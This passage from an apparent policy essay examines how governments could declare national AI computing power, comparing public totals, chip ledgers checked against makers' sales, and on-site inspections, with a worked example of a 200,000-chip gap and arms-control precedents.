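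The cost of reaching a given score also falls fastest at the beginning. Roodman and Bye find that it drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. A limit based on today's best models would therefore lose much of its meaning in the first year. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier on several measures, and people are unlikely to declare their gaming computers.

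Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. This is sensible, but the panel would have to act more often than the experts who review the Register's categories about every three years. Over three years, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed compounds to 27-fold, and a 13-fold yearly fall to about 2,200-fold. Frequent revision would also bring back the problem Calder had with its mortars. Each time the limit fell, a country's declared total would jump, even if nobody there had trained anything new.

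## Designing a national declaration of AI computing power

A government that wants to declare its AI computing power must choose a unit, a size threshold and a reporting trigger. It must also decide who reads the figures, what those readers may check, and how to treat chips used for secret work.

A public national total would be much like a country's report to the UN Register. Declaring sites and opening them to inspection would resemble the Vienna Document. In an intermediate design, a country would declare a total backed by a confidential ledger, and officials would match the ledger against the chip makers' sales. This design has no close counterpart among the arms declarations. The matching is possible because there are few chip makers.

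| | Annual public total | Total backed by a ledger | Declared sites open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | H100-equivalents | Chips of each model, by owner | Chips of each model, by site, with serial numbers |
| Threshold | Owners of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more | Owners of 100 or more | Any cluster above 16 |
| Trigger | Installed on 31 December | Purchase, resale or retirement | Presence at a site, with notice before a move |
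| Classified chips | Inside the total, or left out with a note | One undivided line | Declared, with lighter inspection |
| Readers | Everyone | Everyone sees the total, a small office sees the ledger | Inspectors and member governments |
| Checks | Outside estimates | Makers' sales records | Counts, serial numbers, monitoring of use |
| What it would show | Rough size and growth | Whether the chips sold are accounted for | What is at each site, and perhaps what it does |
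| What it would miss | Location, use and moderate lies | Use, and chips outside the makers' records | Sites that nobody declared |

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. The other thresholds are only examples.

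Publishing a national total costs almost nothing and doesn't require any company to name its customers. Analysts would compare the total with their own estimates, but these are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Google's chips alone is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide, so a government could leave out a few hundred thousand chips and stay within a range like that. It could include its secret chips in the total, which hides the military share, or leave them out and state that it has done so, which at least lets readers know the total is a minimum.

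The ledger makes a false total easier to expose, and lying is no longer worthwhile once exposure is likely enough. Each owner would report which chips it bought, from whom, and what happened to them. A small office with staff from several countries would compare these reports with the chipmakers' sales. Companies would probably accept this more readily than publishing the reports, since a list of customers and deliveries is valuable to competitors.

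Inspectors could go further and look at the chips themselves. With enough access, they could also monitor what the chips were doing, which neither of the other designs covers. But they could still miss chips at undeclared sites, just as arms inspectors could miss tanks in an unlisted warehouse.

### What published proposals ask for

Most proposals call for much more than a national total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven call for a registry of where chips are, six for tracking production, five for reports on how owners use their compute, and seven for on-site inspectors. None calls for only a national total, though this is partly because the paper considered only proposals with detailed verification or enforcement measures.

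*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the proposal closest to aggregate reporting. Makers and sellers would notify a registry of every transfer of the most advanced chips, and the registry would track each chip from factory to destruction. It could start with reports from just Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. Governments would also share "limited, aggregated information" about data centres and cloud computing jobs on their territory.

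Under Belfield's proposal, states that stayed outside the eventual agreement would also lose access to the best chips. That gives governments a reason to take part, which the UN Register never did. But Belfield expects the international agency behind the agreement to consist of American allies, without China. The system would then produce the most detail about countries that already trust one another, as the OSCE exchanges do now.

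In the six-layer framework of Baker and colleagues, companies confidentially declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. Verifiers then check that the declared uses happened as described and obeyed the rules, and that no undeclared uses took place in known or hidden data centres. The six layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to do both checks alone, so the others serve as backup. The three that rely on people could start fairly soon, while the technical ones need much more research.

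Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than chip use, because a list of chips doesn't contain a company's models or algorithms. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although an enemy could have used that information to choose targets. This is a good argument for starting with ownership, but even a perfect record of ownership doesn't show how the chips are used. If 3 million honestly declared chips spent 5 per cent of their time on secret work, they would do as much secret computing as 150,000 hidden chips running full time.

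Scher and colleagues wrote the most demanding proposal. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). Within 120 days, each member would submit a register of all its clusters above the limit, listing the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Members would also accept "continuous on-site verification" of how they use the chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

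The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues themselves expect to cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but they expect the smallest ones to take two years. This order makes sense, since the largest clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

Work from 2026 focuses on which of these checks would work soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries feasible in the near term. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods of enforcing American export controls, each of which could be running in about a year. They rate checks of shipping documents as low in effectiveness and on-site inspections as high. They also give a high rating to a method that nobody yet uses for export controls, in which a trusted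 server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A slow reply means the chip may be further away than its owner claims. The method provides little information about chips still in a warehouse.

Governments already hold some of the relevant records, but they collected them to control companies and exports rather than to inform one another. In 2024, American companies had to notify the US government of large data centres and very large training runs, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Exporters still file the details of each shipment, and the government keeps these filings confidential. According to Avellar and Grunewald, such records can be used to total past shipments but don't show how many chips a foreign data centre has today. Only specially approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, have to keep inventory logs and report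 twice a year.

These reports are probably the closest thing to a working ledger of chips, but they go to one government and cover only chips in other countries. An export filing records chips shipped to Malaysia, but not those an American company sold in Texas. China would be unlikely to open its records to a system that left out the chips it worries about most.

### A worked ledger

Suppose chip makers have sold 4.0 million AI chips into a country, each roughly as fast as an H100, and the country's declaration accounts for 3.8 million of them.

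| Line | Million chips | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 4.0 | Makers' sales records |
| Civilian | 3.1 | Company accounts, electricity use, visits |
| Military | 0.5 | Nothing outside the government |
| Retired | 0.2 | Proof of destruction, if anyone keeps it |
| Unexplained | 0.2 | – |

The unexplained chips are 5 per cent of the total, which sounds like a rounding error. With the same assumptions as in the earlier training example (10^15 operations per second per chip, 40 per cent of top speed, 90 days), they could perform

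200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 operations

This is more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 and more than 600 times the limit in the draft treaty. These chips would reach that limit in about three and a half hours.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip registry with nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. In both systems, a small percentage error can hide a dangerous quantity. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1 per cent is ten bombs' worth. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from chips likewise depends on the number that are unmonitored, not their share of the total. If the country's stock grew to 10 million chips, a ledger that was still 95 per cent complete would be missing 500,000.

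A real ledger based on public information would have much larger gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 78 per cent of the world's AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. These figures give a rough idea of what a government would know at the start, but one that can order companies to disclose their records should do far better.

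### Why the figures might not match

The whole gap of 200,000 chips could have an innocent explanation. Makers count chips when they sell them, while data centres may count them only once they are running. If a fifth of this country's chips were not yet running, as in Epoch AI's world estimates, that would be 800,000 chips, four times the gap. Makers and owners therefore need to count chips at the same point. Owners could report chips when they buy them and list those in storage separately.

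The threshold also creates gaps. If only owners of 100 chips or more have to report, 2,000 universities and small companies with 50 chips each would account for half of the missing chips without anyone breaking a rule. Lowering the threshold would fix this but require 2,000 more forms.

Resale is harder to deal with. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others through server builders, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world. Under American law, a maker is generally not responsible for a chip after a distributor resells it, unless the maker knew the reseller planned to divert it. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through this network isn't feasible, and would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies aren't selling directly to banned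 customers.

In the example, traders might have sold 200,000 chips abroad without telling anyone, which would explain the whole gap. Smuggling into the country is more worrying, because the smuggled chips were never on the makers' list of sales to it, so the ledger can balance while they sit in a data centre. They would show up as a gap in the ledger of the country they came from, so the method works much better if many countries keep ledgers, including those that chips only pass through.

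Domestic production can defeat the method altogether. If 1.0 million of the 4.0 million chips were made domestically, the government could have their makers report only 0.8 million. Recorded sales would then fall to 3.8 million, and the gap would disappear. As with home-built tanks, no foreign seller could contradict the return.

Other governments could look for a mismatch further up the supply chain. Only three companies produce the fast memory that most AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The draft treaty would monitor memory, circuits, packaging and assembly, and would stop production at any plant where monitoring was impossible.

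This check would work much better on the United States than on China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so foreign production records could in principle confirm an American total. China is building its own supply chain, and Belfield's list of six reporting companies doesn't include Huawei or any other Chinese maker. Taiwan's status also complicates verification. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

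### The military line

Other governments could learn more from a single figure of 0.5 million military chips than most defence ministries would like. That is about 14 per cent of the 3.6 million chips in use, and the military chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. Annual declarations would also show whether the military share was growing. If the country's whole stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, a military total of 1.25 million would mean the share was unchanged, while 2 million would give other governments reason to ask why it had risen.

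The line for military chips doesn't show whether they sit in one huge cluster that could train a frontier model or in 500 small ones that sort satellite photographs and order spare parts. It also leaves out any civilian chips that the armed forces rent. Splitting the line by cluster size would help a great deal, but a ministry with one very large cluster might consider that cluster's existence the main secret.

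A more basic problem is that a government can use the military line to hide any gap. If it had 200,000 chips unaccounted for, it could make the ledger balance by raising that line from 0.5 to 0.7 million, and nobody outside the government could tell. The retired line has the same problem, since a chip declared as scrap may still be running. Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

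Inspection makes the civilian line much harder to abuse. Suppose the government hid the gap there instead, by declaring 3.3 million civilian chips when only 3.1 million existed. About 6 per cent of the entries would be false. Inspectors who asked to see the chips for 60 randomly chosen entries would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. A ledger and inspections therefore work better together than either does alone, because a dishonest government has to invent ledger entries, which inspectors can test.

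Inspectors would have to confirm that the equipment works, as well as read its serial number, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. They describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server company Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors replicas in place of servers that had gone to China.

Baker and colleagues argue that a government trying to hide a violation will choose the place where detection is least likely, so the whole system is only as strong as its weakest check. With a ledger and civilian inspections in place, the weakest check would be the one on the military line of the declaration. The draft treaty allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Militaries may not agree to anything stricter, but this puts the lightest checks where a hidden project would most likely be.

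Counting chips at the gate is a partial answer. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside certain missile factories for years, weighed large vehicles as they left and in some cases X-rayed the cargo. Inspectors at a military data centre could count the chips going in and out without learning what they did inside. That would confirm the 0.5 million. Counting would not work for a military site that the government had never declared, and the 200,000 missing chips might be at such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. One site with 200,000 chips would be very hard to miss, but many small sites could look like ordinary buildings.

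### A first step or a substitute

A weak declaration may be all that governments can agree on for now, since nobody expects the United States and China to accept permanent inspectors in their data centres next year. People who want verification disagree about whether to welcome such a declaration.

Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding system, but their hypothetical plan starts with very little. In the first stage, the two countries track chips and make "limited declarations" of the results. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, while other countries voluntarily report how many large data centres and models they have. Limits and inspections come later. Belfield's plan is similarly gradual, starting with a registry and then adding random audits.

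Officials are meant to learn by doing. They agree on what counts as an AI chip, find out which companies can't say what they own, and get used to answering questions from abroad while the stakes are low. A government that has published a total for five years may also find it harder to argue that the existence of its data centres is secret.

Europe's military agreements are the best precedent. In 1975, governments promised to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, with no inspections. In 1986, they agreed to inspections that a state could not refuse, and in 1990 the Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of data on units. Nuclear inspections also developed in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but its members did not agree on the model for its standard inspections until the early 1970s. The 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden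 a weapons programme from inspectors visiting its declared sites, and the agency then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

Both cases took more than a decade, and neither shows that the early declarations caused the later inspections. The Soviet Union had objected to on-site inspections for most of the Cold War and accepted them soon after Gorbachev came to power. The change of leader probably mattered more than eleven years of practice at announcing manoeuvres. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared their weapons or factories and inspectors went to see them. These treaties are good evidence that inspectors need a declaration to work from, but because they introduced declarations and inspections together, they provide no evidence that a declaration alone leads to inspections later.

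The opposing argument is that a weak declaration takes the place of a strong one. A government can point to its annual return whenever anyone asks for more, and diplomats who have spent years negotiating a form are reluctant to start again. The UN Register fits this argument rather well. Governments described its limits as temporary in 1991, but 35 years later it still has no inspections. The UN spending report continued after the plan to verify budget cuts ended, and shorter forms were later added. The Global Exchange rules out verification.

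Biological weapons may be the closest parallel to AI, because private companies own much of the relevant equipment. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information on their laboratories every year. They later tried to negotiate inspections, but the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against the plan in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets, as Belfield notes, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The yearly exchange continues without inspections. AI companies might oppose inspections for the same reason, since they have at least as many secrets to protect.

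These cases show convincingly that weak declarations often lead nowhere, but they are much weaker evidence that such declarations prevent something better. The drug companies objected to inspectors in their laboratories, and would have done so if the yearly exchange had never existed. They didn't say that the exchange was good enough. Holding out for something stronger can also fail. The Western delegations that rejected a weak version of holdings reporting in 1994 waited three decades for the General Assembly even to ask for the data in firmer terms.

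The substitute argument is stronger when a declaration relieves pressure that would otherwise have led to verification. This could happen in the months after a serious AI accident, when governments might agree to a great deal. Scher and colleagues say that voluntary submission of chips for monitoring probably can't provide enough assurance, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. If leaders responded to an accident by publishing a total, they could claim to have acted even though that suspicion remained.

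A modest declaration is most useful as a first step if it creates records that nobody could reconstruct later. Baker and colleagues note that a system for tracking new chips would have trouble with those already sold, although inspectors might trace many of them afterwards. A government could therefore publish only a national total while requiring makers and owners to keep records of serial numbers, sales and transfers, in case it later agreed to share them. If the example country began keeping these records today, they would omit the 4.0 million chips already sold there. If it began a year later and its stock grew 2.5-fold in that year, they would omit 10 million.
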